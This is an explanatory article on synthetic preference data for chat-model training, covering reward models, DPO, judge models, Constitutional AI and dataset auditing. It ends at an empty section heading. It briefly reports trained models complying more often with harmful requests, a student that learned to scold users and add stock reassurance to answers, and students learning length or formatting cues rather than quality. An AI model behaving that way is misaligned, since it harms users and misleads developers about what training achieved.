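# Synthetic preference data: replacing human labellers with language models, and auditing the result

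## What preference data is and how language models came to supply it

Preference data is chat model training data made up of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response is better. Once a model can write fluently and follow instructions, developers use this data to train it to give answers that people like more. Paid human workers used to make the comparisons, but language models now make many of them and write many of the responses. The result is called synthetic preference data.

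*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a short example from PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on the responses of many models. A person asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers only "Jacob Zuma". OpenAI's GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, warns that political positions change, and suggests checking a recent source. The person prefers GPT-4's answer.

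Software for this kind of training needs little else. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.dpo* describes an item as three pieces of text: a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The prompt is included because a preference only makes sense between answers to the same question. Training should make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Lambert stresses in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the subject, that both responses may be wrong and the chosen one merely less so. The label also doesn't record why a response was chosen. Accuracy is the obvious explanation here, since Ramaphosa replaced Zuma in 2018, but the chosen answer is also longer and more cautious, and a model that trains on thousands of such pairs may pick up the length and caution as well.

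### From a comparison to a training signal

The usual way to turn such marks into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward, and that the response with the higher score wins more often, though not always. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the two responses, and $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is

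$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

where $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

Suppose the Ramaphosa answer has a score of 2.0 and the Zuma answer 1.0. Then $e^{2.0}$ is about 7.39, $e^{1.0}$ is about 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum is about 0.73, so the Ramaphosa answer should win about 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same figure, because the formula depends only on the gap between the scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that comparisons can never determine an absolute score. A high reward therefore means only that a response should beat lower-scoring responses to the same prompt, not that it is good.

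Nobody observes these scores, so developers estimate them with a reward model: usually a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its parameters, $\phi$, to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $y_w$ the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser), $r_\phi$ the reward model's score, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all pairs. With scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the example contributes $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31, to the loss. If the labeller had preferred the Zuma answer, the same scores would have contributed about 1.31, and training would have moved them towards the opposite order.

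The reward model is a step on the way to the student, the chat model that the developers actually want to improve. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers, sample pairs of answers from it, ask people to compare them, and fit a reward model to the verdicts. The student then writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the student's parameters, $\theta$, to maximise

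$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the student gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same quantity for a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the student from before this phase. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student has moved from the reference, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Without the penalty, the student could start producing kinds of text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or settle on a handful of high-scoring answers.

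Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Its derivation starts from a known result: for any reward $r$, the best possible student under the objective above is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

with $Z(x)$ the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

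Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs nothing except that difference. Write $\rho_\theta(x, y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, that is, how many times likelier the student is than the reference model to give response $y$. What remains is a loss on the student itself:

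$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\log \rho_\theta(x, y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

When training begins, student and reference are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the formula gives each response a probability of 0.5. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the two logarithms must differ by 10 to reach the 0.73 of the example, which means the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one must grow about 22,000-fold. Small shifts in the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) can produce a change this large, because the probability of a response is a product over all its tokens.

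The loss depends only on the gap between the ratios, so it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely, provided the rejected one drops faster. The rejected responses therefore deserve as much scrutiny as the chosen ones. Each update also gives more weight to pairs that the student currently ranks against their labels. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. However, the weighting also tends to give mislabelled pairs more influence, because a competent student will tend to rank them against their labels.

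### Who does which job

Neither loss identifies who made the comparison, so it can come from a crowdworker, a doctor or another language model. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the RLHF procedure with a model's preferences in place of people's. The algebra is unchanged, but a reward model trained on one model's verdicts estimates that model's preferences, and it predicts human preferences only as far as the two agree.

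The responses in a preference dataset can come from a different source than the rankings. On-policy data uses responses from the student itself or a close relative, such as an earlier checkpoint (a version saved partway through training). In reinforcement learning proper, the term is stricter and covers only data from the most recent version of the model. Lambert reports a common assumption that on-policy pairs work best, because models write differently and comparisons between another model's texts may miss the student's own faults. He adds that the need for on-policy data is not well documented. Public datasets usually don't contain on-policy data for the model being trained. As a partial remedy, Rafailov and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the reference model on the dataset's chosen responses before DPO starts.

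A language model can take over four jobs: writing the prompts, writing the responses, ranking them, and grading the student at the end. In one example from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a public dataset with AI labels, the prompt asks for the consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements. It came from a collection of shared chatbot conversations. Four models, the generators, wrote candidate responses. GPT-4, the judge, rated how well each response followed the instruction on a scale from 1 to 5. It gave a 3 to Falcon-40B-Instruct, a 4 to its own answer, and a 5 each to LLaMA2-70B-Chat and UltraLM-13B. To turn ratings into pairs, somebody takes the top-rated response as the chosen one and draws a lower-rated response at random as the rejected one.

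GPT-4's stated reason for the two lower scores was a lack of detail. One of the answers with full marks also discusses large weekly doses, which were not part of the question. One example is not enough to show that the judge favours length, but a student model trained on this pair would still learn from the verdict.

An evaluator, which may be a person or a model, grades the finished student. The result is often a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the evaluator prefers the student's response to a reference response. One model can fill several of these roles. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 was both a generator and the judge. Cui and colleagues also trained another model on critiques that GPT-4 had written, then used GPT-4 to grade that model's critiques. Such a grade is not independent evidence that the training data was good. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a strong model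 can replace human annotators and judge fairly, and that this assumption does not hold in every situation.

### From crowdworkers to model-made pairs

People made the comparisons in the early systems. OpenAI's 2020 summarisation dataset holds 92,858 human-labelled pairs, and Anthropic's helpfulness dataset holds 118,263. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic paper that introduced the term RLAIF, used a model guided by written principles to label harmlessness but kept human labels for helpfulness. Lambert, in the companion chapter *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, dates the wider change to the arrival of GPT-4, because earlier models were too unreliable to supervise a data pipeline. UltraFeedback came out in October 2023 with 340,025 pairs, more than any human-labelled set its makers compared it with, and Lambert credits it with starting the rapid adoption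 of DPO. By the end of 2025, some developers had also stopped using a model to judge responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, describes a preference dataset in which a large model wrote every chosen response and a small one wrote every rejected response. According to Lambert, the leading companies still regard their human comparisons as a competitive advantage, and outsiders do not know in what proportion they mix human and AI labels.

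The Olmo recipe assigns preference labels without a judge comparing the answers. For 200,000 prompts, Qwen3 32B supplied the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size, supplied the rejected one. The recipe relies on the larger model being generally better, so some labels are presumably wrong on problems easy enough for both. Further training on the large model's answers alone had made the student worse, but DPO on the pairs raised the 32-billion-parameter student's score from 66.2 to 70.7 on a set of competition mathematics problems and from 75.8 to 81.9 on a coding benchmark. Its score on one test of following precise instructions fell from 83.9 to 80.6. For Olmo's non-reasoning model, the developers added judge-labelled pairs to this kind of data and found that the two kinds of pair complemented each other.

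### What an audit has to establish

"Chosen" can thus mean that a person liked a response, that GPT-4 rated it higher, or that a bigger model wrote it, and the three text fields look the same either way. An audit of preference data has to establish where each item came from, whether the labels mean what they are supposed to mean, and how training on them affects a student model.

The three-field format stores only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. It has no field for provenance, the record of who or what produced each item, with which model and prompt, and when. The full UltraFeedback entry on vitamin D identifies the four models that generated the responses and the model that judged them. If only the three fields are kept, a reader could mistake the judge's preference for a pharmacist's.

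Labels can be consistent and still measure something other than general quality. UltraFeedback's judge scored four aspects of each response, and a widely used version of the dataset combines those scores into one verdict. *Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 random pairs from that version with other models. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, while a scorer trained to assess safety agreed only 45.2% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The paper interprets this as a sign that the labels favour helpfulness over safety where the two conflict. However, the prompts come from general instruction and question-answering collections, and many of them may raise few safety issues for the scorer to assess. The figures are therefore better evidence that the labels carry no information about safety than that they favour less safe responses.

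Even reading all of the data may not reveal the effects of training on it. Bai and colleagues observed that preference labels often stay private, and that publishing them reveals little about the aims of training, because nobody can take in the combined effect of tens of thousands of judgements. Experiments can reveal more. Ai2 (2026) describes how the interpretability company Goodfire investigated a side effect of preference training in Olmo. The model had improved in general but complied more often with harmful requests, for instance when they were part of a fictional story. Goodfire traced part of the change to individual pairs in which the chosen response went along with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. The researchers then altered the data and measured whether the behaviour became less common. They needed the text of every pair, the model's checkpoints from before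 and after preference training, and the recipe for that training, all of which Ai2 had published.

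## Writing the prompts and candidate responses

Developers choose the prompts first, because the student model is trained directly only on the kinds of request they include. The candidate responses then limit what the student can learn from a label. If both answers to a prompt contain the same mistake, ranking one above the other will not correct it.

### Where prompts come from

Self-Instruct, which Yizhong Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, grows a large set of prompts from a small one. It starts with 175 tasks that people wrote. A program shows a language model eight tasks from the pool, asks for new ones, throws out any whose wording is too close to an existing task, and adds the rest to the pool for the next round. Alpaca, a Stanford dataset made with a variant of this method, has 52,000 prompts, according to Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation*. Subjects missing from the seed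 tasks tend to stay missing, and the wording check lets through fifty requests for different recipes. When someone groups the prompts by meaning, they find that a handful of topics fill most of the set, even though there are few exact duplicates.

Personas are one way to make prompts more varied. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an earlier family of Ai2 models, used about 250,000 one-line descriptions of people, such as "A machine learning researcher focused on neural networks". The developers joined each description to an instruction such as "create a coding problem" and sent the result to GPT-4o, which produced about 220,000 mathematics problems, 35,000 coding problems and 29,980 prompts with a constraint that a program can check, such as an exact number of paragraphs. Leaving the persona data out of supervised fine-tuning (the earlier stage, in which a model imitates example answers) lowered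 the score on IFEval, a test of obeying such constraints, from 72.8 to 53.6.

Part of that drop probably reflects lost practice on the test's own format rather than the loss of personas, because the 25 types of constraint in the prompts came from IFEval. A persona changes the setting of a task but may leave its form unchanged. A test with unfamiliar constraints would show whether the gain depended on that practice. Persona prompts did less well at the preference stage. Those for mathematics and code did not raise their target scores and slightly lowered the average, and the developers kept only the prompts with constraints.

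Real queries cover things that nobody would think to put in a seed list. When *Tulu 3* removed WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, from supervised fine-tuning, the win rate on the chat test AlpacaEval fell from 12.4% to 7.5%. But such a collection reflects whoever used the service. In a set of 57,819 chat prompts for a later training stage of *Olmo 3*, the name Natsuki appeared 1,284 times, Monika 1,243 times and Sayori 1,076 times. All three are characters in one video game, and WildChat users had been role-playing with them. *Olmo 3* cut each character to ten prompts at most and limited WildChat to 35% of the preference prompts. Counting the names and topics in a prompt set reveals this kind of fault.

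It is harder to tell from the text whether users consented. UltraFeedback draws 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had posted online. *Tulu 3* excluded ShareGPT because those users had not agreed to have their conversations used in training.

### A pool of different models

Many later recipes follow UltraFeedback. Cui and colleagues gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from Pythia-12B to GPT-4 and included LLaMA2-Chat in three sizes. To make the answers differ more, they also gave each model a randomly chosen principle, which is an extra instruction to stress, for example, honesty or helpfulness. This gave 255,864 responses. Four responses to a prompt allow up to six pairs, so the dataset has far more pairs than prompts.

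The pool includes both small and large LLaMA2 models so that the same style appears in both good and bad answers. If all the good answers came from one family of models and all the bad ones from another, a student could learn to recognise a family's style instead of the quality of the answers.

The *Tulu 3* recipe updates this design:

1. Take prompts from the supervised fine-tuning data, from unused parts of the same sources, and from sets written to test constraints.
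2. Draw four models per prompt from a refreshed pool. For some prompts, take one response from the student's own fine-tuned checkpoint.
3. Have GPT-4o rate each response for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, and average the four ratings.
4. Pair the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one, as in UltraFeedback.

The result was 354,192 pairs, of which the 8-billion-parameter student used 271,409 and the 70-billion-parameter student 334,302. Training on the new mix instead of UltraFeedback raised the smaller student's average score by 1.8 points and the larger one's by 3.3. The developers suspect that the larger student gained more because most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models weaker than itself. A pool of responses becomes outdated in this way, and the sign is that the student's own answers are already better than the chosen ones.

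Preference data can also suffer when nearly all the candidate responses are good. For its non-reasoning model, *Olmo 3* first updated the older recipe with stronger generators and a newer judge, but the student averaged 55.4, against 55.5 with the old data. The paper attributes this to the chosen and rejected responses hardly differing, since nearly all of them were now good. Including a weak model's response in every set of candidates raised the average to 56.3, and using the worst response as the rejected one raised it to 57.4.

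*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a paper on choosing which responses to label, reports a similar result. DPO raised the mean score on four benchmarks by 0.112 when the candidates came from all 30 models in the pool. The gain was 0.073 with only the 15 smallest models and 0.017 with only the 15 largest. A developer can spot the problem before training because the judge's ratings bunch near the top of the scale.

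### Responses from the student itself

The case for on-policy responses is that DPO makes particular texts more or less likely, so training on a pair that the student would almost never have written may not correct the student's own mistakes. *Tulu 3* provides the most direct test. Using the same prompts, it compared pairs written entirely by other models, pairs in which one response always came from the student, and a mixture of both. Including the student's responses improved the average score over using other models alone. This supports on-policy data but doesn't fully isolate its effect. If the other models usually wrote the better answer, the student's text would mostly have been on the rejected side, and the experiment doesn't test pairs in which both responses came from the student. Lambert also points to early Claude models and Llama 2, which went through several rounds of preference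 training. That evidence is weaker because each round brought more training as well as fresher responses.

On-policy responses are clearly not essential, since Olmo's reasoning model improved on pairs from two unrelated Qwen models.

Sampling the student twice can produce two nearly identical answers. Lambert reproduces a pair that ChatGPT once offered for comparison, in which the answers were so similar that the choice between them was mostly noise. An auditor can find such pairs by looking for high overlap in wording and for labels that flip when the judge sees the pair again. Pairs in which both answers make the same false claim are harder to find, because comparing the answers doesn't reveal the error. Repeated rounds of training on a student's own output can also narrow the range of answers it gives.

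### One strong model and one weak model

The reasoning version of Olmo needed responses with visible chains of reasoning. Few open models could supply them, so *Olmo 3* used only Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, both with reasoning switched on, instead of a large pool of models. The 200,000 prompts included 40,701 from WildChat and 32,778 from UltraFeedback. *Olmo 3* filtered the chosen responses, removed prompts that overlapped with test questions, and trained the model for one pass over the data. It also tried different dataset sizes, because too much preference training lowers some scores.

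The strong model averaged 83.2 on a set of ten benchmarks, and the weak one averaged 35.1. A 7-billion-parameter student started at 70.3, fell to 64.5 after imitating the strong model's answers, and reached 72.9 after DPO on the pairs. The non-reasoning version used 259,922 prompts with reasoning switched off and added 10,000 longer conversations.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that the gap in quality between two responses matters more than how good either is. In its main experiment, the chosen responses came from a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, and the student was the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model before preference training. DPO on these pairs gave an average score 0.4 points higher than DPO on the official Tülu 3 preference data, so the chosen responses need not come from a frontier model.

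The weakness of the recipe is that the label always follows the author. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how much this gives away. Take a property that has nothing to do with quality, such as the use of bullet points. Let $p_c$ be the share of the strong model's responses that have it and $p_r$ the share of the weak model's. If the two models write independently, someone who guesses the label from bullet points alone, and tosses a coin when both responses or neither have them, will be right with probability

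$$\mathrm{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose the strong model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the weak one in 40%. Only the strong response has them in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of pairs, and the two responses match in another 44%. Picking the response with bullet points, and flipping a coin when the two match, therefore identifies the strong response in 70% of pairs without considering content. A larger dataset doesn't change that figure. With a varied pool of models, the one that uses more bullet points is sometimes on the chosen side and sometimes on the rejected side, so the cue weakens, but it doesn't vanish if better models do use more bullet points.

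To test this, Curci and colleagues kept the prompts of an existing preference dataset and replaced its responses with those of fixed model pairs. Training on the original data, which came from many generators and a judge, raised the average score of a small OLMo 2 model by 4.80 points. The single-pair versions lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Length was one cue that separated chosen from rejected responses. Qwen3-4B's chosen response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's rejected one in 82% of pairs, against 55% in the original data. Pairs of OLMo 2 models had almost no difference in length, but students trained on them still did poorly. On grade-school mathematics problems, a simple classifier given only formatting features, such as bold type and hash marks, distinguished chosen from rejected responses in two single-pair datasets. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random chosen response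 above a random rejected one, was 83% for one and 100% for the other.

The fault shows up in training when a student keeps getting better at telling chosen from rejected responses but its benchmark scores do not improve. Students ranked the single-pair data correctly about 27% more often than the original data, yet learned less from it. An auditor can also look for the fault before training by running the classifier test separately on mathematics, code and chat, because opposite habits in two subjects can cancel out in the combined result.

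These results conflict with those of *Olmo 3*, which reports that a 7-billion-parameter student averaged 57.6 when trained on strong and weak pairs alone and 55.5 when trained on the older judged data. The two experiments used different students, prompts and benchmarks, and *Olmo 3* also tuned the mix of prompts and the amount of data. Curci and colleagues trained no student above 8 billion parameters. They also did not remove the formatting cues and train again, so their explanation of the cause remains an inference. When they drew responses from nine models, still without a judge, the average improved for three of four students, but the gains were much smaller than those from judged data. The best result in *Olmo 3*, 60.4, also came from adding judged pairs to the strong and weak ones. A single pair of models can work, but a developer should compare it with a more varied set before relying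 on it.

In one fifth of Olmo's strong and weak pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. As a partial remedy, the developers limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. The student trained with this limit initially scored somewhat lower in mathematics, but after the later reinforcement learning stage it performed better than the one trained without the limit.

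### Pairs built to differ in a known way

Sometimes the developer can decide in advance what makes one response better. Lambert describes a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A model writes one poem from the full request and another from the request without the letter g condition. The dataset stores both under the full request, with the first as chosen and the second as rejected. In mathematics, a correct answer can be the chosen response and an incorrect one the rejected.

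*Tulu 3* built close to 20,000 pairs on this principle. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to relax one constraint, and the answer to the rewritten prompt became the rejected response to the original. These pairs raised the IFEval score significantly and did little harm to the average score. For longer conversations, *Olmo 3* let the two versions differ only in the last turn, so that the label could refer only to that turn.

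The two responses may also differ in unintended ways. In Lambert's example, the poem without the constraint was also a worse poem. An answer to a mathematics problem can reach the right number through faulty reasoning and still pass a check on the final answer. Comparing the length, style and general quality of the two responses shows whether the intended difference is the only one.

A constraint in the prompt does not guarantee a correct label either. In another experiment, *Tulu 3* generated over 66,000 prompts with added constraints, had the usual judge pick the chosen responses, and then ran a program to check whether those responses met the constraints. Only about 26,000 did, so in roughly six pairs out of ten the chosen response broke the constraint that the pair was supposed to teach. Yet the verified pairs raised the IFEval score by only 1 point and slightly lowered the average, so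 the final mix for the smaller student contains an unverified set of 65,530 pairs. Many of the chosen responses in that set probably break their constraints too, and running the same program on them would show how many.

### Filters, duplicates and test questions

Filtering removes broken or unsuitable text, but it can introduce a new cue if it treats chosen and rejected responses differently. *Olmo 3* filtered the chosen responses for irrelevant topics and mentions of other models' identities, but left the rejected responses alone because a bad response may provide a useful contrast. A sentence such as "I am Qwen" can therefore remain only in the rejected responses. This is harmless, since Olmo should not call itself Qwen. But filtering Chinese text from only the chosen responses would teach the student to avoid Chinese. Counting how often the filtered feature appears on each side, before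 and after filtering, shows whether the filter has created an imbalance.

Duplicates inflate a dataset's apparent size. *Tulu 3* expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by combining the four responses to each prompt in more ways, without adding any prompts. The average score hardly changed, and scores on three benchmarks fell slightly. Adding unique prompts did help. The number of distinct prompts is therefore a better measure of a preference dataset's size than the number of pairs, and near-duplicates should count once.

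Test questions in the training data inflate benchmark scores. UltraFeedback included every prompt from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures whether models repeat common falsehoods. Cui and colleagues searched for 13-word sequences shared with three other test sets and removed 48 items. They did not check other benchmarks thoroughly and advised users to do so. *Tulu 3* used a copy of UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA prompts.

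Their own check counts a token in a test question as matched if it lies in a run of eight tokens that also occurs in a training prompt. The question counts as leaked if more than half of its tokens match the same training item. This catches mathematics problems in which only the numbers have changed, and it led them to remove 11.3% of one mathematics dataset. The check misses thorough paraphrases, and because it compares only prompts, it also misses test answers inside responses. The developers tried comparing meanings instead, but could not reliably tell paraphrases from different questions on the same subject. Signs of leakage include a benchmark score well above the score on newly written questions of the same kind, or a drop in the score once the overlapping items are removed. The Tülu scores fell slightly after such cleaning.

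### The record to keep for each item

Several of these faults can't be detected from the prompt and the two responses alone. For example, UltraFeedback's generators received hidden principles, and Tülu's relaxed-constraint responses answered a different prompt from the one they are paired with. A later audit therefore needs a provenance record with the following fields.

| Field | What an auditor can check with it |
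|---|---|
| Prompt source, licence and original identifier | Consent, and over-representation of one source |
| How the prompt was made: seed tasks, persona, model, instruction | Narrow topics and repeated forms |
| Exact text sent to each generator, including hidden instructions | Whether both responses answered the stored prompt |
| Generator and version for each response, with date and sampling settings | Whether authorship or style predicts the label |
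| Student checkpoint, if it wrote a response | Whether the data is still on-policy |
| All candidate responses, including unused ones | Lack of contrast, and biased selection of pairs |
| Rule that set the label: judge and ratings, model size, constraint or known answer | What "chosen" means for this pair |
| Results of any constraint, answer or code check, for both responses | Chosen responses that fail their own test |
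| Filters applied to each side, with versions and thresholds | Differences that filtering created |
| Duplicate group, and the test sets and matching method used | Inflated size and leaked test questions |

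## Getting rankings from a judge model

Once a prompt has several candidate responses, the recipe needs a way to pick the chosen one. Olmo's strong and weak pairs are labelled according to which model wrote each response. Most other recipes use a judge, usually a general-purpose language model with a carefully written prompt.

### How a verdict becomes a label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2024) describes a typical judge prompt. It opens with an instruction, which may be a simple request to pick the better response or detailed guidelines like those given to human raters. One or more worked examples can follow. The prompt then gives the user's request and the two responses, and ends with text such as "Preferred Response=", so that the judge's next token should be the number of the better response.

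The simplest way to read the result is to take the token that the judge writes. A developer with access to the judge's probabilities can learn more. If the options are A and B, and the judge gives those two tokens the probabilities $P(\mathrm{A})$ and $P(\mathrm{B})$, the label is

$$p = \frac{P(\mathrm{A})}{P(\mathrm{A}) + P(\mathrm{B})}$$

Suppose A gets 0.30 and B gets 0.15, with the rest spread over other tokens. Then $p$ is 0.67. A hard label records only that A won, whereas a soft label keeps the 0.67. To train a reward model on soft labels, developers replace the loss for a single pair with

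$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1 - p) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. This loss is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, so a label of 0.67 asks for a gap of about 0.7 between the scores. A hard label sets $p$ to 1, and then no finite gap is large enough: every further increase lowers the loss a little more. Hard labels therefore treat a near coin-toss like an obvious win. The three-field format has no place for the 0.67, so a dataset in that format keeps only the winner.

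The judge can also generate its reasoning before giving a verdict. Lee and colleagues first prompted the judge to explain which response was better, then added that explanation to the prompt and asked for the verdict. This consistently raised agreement with human labels, while detailed instructions and worked examples helped only on some tasks.

A third method scores each response on its own. Lee and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 10 and used the whole distribution over the ten possible ratings:

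$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\, P(i \mid y, x)$$

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8, the probability-weighted score is 7.1. Ranking four responses this way takes four ratings, whereas comparing every pair takes six comparisons. Whole-number ratings often tie, as when two of the vitamin D answers each got a 5, but the weighted score breaks many of these ties.

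### Constitutional AI

Lambert calls Constitutional AI the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in RLHF. Bai and colleagues wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harmfulness. People supplied 16 written principles (the "constitution") and a few worked examples, and models did the remaining work in two stages.

The critique-and-revision stage produces example answers:

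1. Start with a model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful, and give it a prompt written to draw out harmful content.
2. Pick a principle at random and ask the model to criticise its own answer in the light of it.
3. Ask the model to rewrite the answer so as to remove the fault.
4. Repeat with newly drawn principles until there are four revisions.
5. Fine-tune a fresh pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

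In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The first answer recommends an app for this. The critique is that doing so invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and the revision advises against it and mentions the legal risk. The training data pairs the original question with the revision and leaves out the critique.

This stage used 182,831 harmful prompts, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a model, plus 135,296 human-written prompts for helpfulness. The first revision nearly always removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions still tended to be less harmful than the originals. Large models did almost as well when they revised without a critique, but Bai and colleagues kept the critiques, partly because they show some of the reasoning. A reward model trained only on human judgements of helpfulness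 gave each successive revision a lower score.

To produce preference pairs, the fine-tuned model from the first stage generates two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate judge, normally a pretrained model without chat training, receives the conversation, one randomly drawn principle, and the responses as options (A) and (B). One principle is to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The judge's prompt ends with "The answer is:", and the relative probability it assigns to the two options becomes a soft label. A single reward model is trained on the resulting 182,831 comparisons, together with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then improves the fine-tuned model against that reward model. Because this model also generated the response pairs, they are on-policy at first.

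Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. But a judge that writes out its reasoning usually ends by naming a winner, and then gives that option a probability near 1 even when the case was close. Bai and colleagues therefore limited such labels to the range from 0.4 to 0.6. The loss above is minimized at a score gap of about 4.6 for a label of 0.99, and about 0.4 for a label of 0.6. The limit preserves which response the judge preferred but discards most of its confidence. Without the limit, the student learned to give more extreme responses.

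Crowdworkers rated the finished models as less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels, at a given level of helpfulness. The finished models also almost never evaded a question. However, the comparison favoured them, because the crowdworkers who graded the models were told to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one. The workers who produced the older human labels had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasion. Part of the gain may therefore come from a clearer statement of what to reward rather than from replacing human labellers with a model.

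Training for too long on the AI labels produced a different fault, in which the student scolded users or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers about harmful subjects. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and excessive reactions, and the answers seemed to improve. With human labellers, the same correction would have required new instructions and another round of labelling.

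### Aspects, written assessments and rubrics

A judge asked only which response is better has to weigh accuracy against tone, detail and safety in a single verdict. Rating each aspect separately avoids this. UltraFeedback and *Tulu 3* both asked for four ratings, but averaging them combines the aspects again. A response rated 5, 5, 5 and 1 has the same mean as one rated 4 on every aspect, but if the 1 is for truthfulness, most developers would prefer the second. Keeping the four ratings lets a developer set a minimum for truthfulness, or change the weights later without calling the judge again.

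*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that when a judge's prompt lists the possible scores, or several criteria, the order of the list also biases the scores it gives. The correction is to rotate the list so that each score appears equally often in each position, then average the results. Fully balancing a five-point scale takes ten calls.

A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment and then gives a verdict or score. This takes more computation per response than an ordinary reward model, which outputs only a number, but a developer can change what the model rewards by editing the prompt, and a reader can check the assessment for factual mistakes. However, the stated reasons may not be what produced the verdict. Several groups have trained models, including Prometheus and Auto-J, only for judging. Lambert reports that few documented training recipes use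 them, and considers a specialized judge unnecessary unless the task depends on private information.

Since late 2024, developers have also written separate criteria for each prompt. In the examples that Lambert reproduces, such a rubric marks some criteria as hard rules, or gives each one a weight, with negative weights for common mistakes. A model usually writes the rubric, sometimes from a reference answer. For the vitamin D question, a short one could look like this:

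| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States that no time of day has a clear advantage | 5 |
| Advises taking the supplement with a meal that contains some fat | 3 |
| Answers the question within the first two sentences | 1 |
| Discusses doses, which the user did not ask about | −2 |

A short answer that meets the first three criteria scores 9. An answer that makes the same two points but adds a long introduction and a discussion of weekly doses scores 6. GPT-4 gave full marks to an answer with that kind of digression, so the rubric would have changed what the label rewards. The rubric also splits one broad judgement into four narrow ones that a pharmacist could check.

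A mistake in the rubric affects every response to the prompt in the same way. If the first line wrongly said that mornings were best, the judge would rank the wrong answers higher every time. A few minutes of an expert's time may therefore do more good when spent on the rubric than on individual verdicts.

### Position bias

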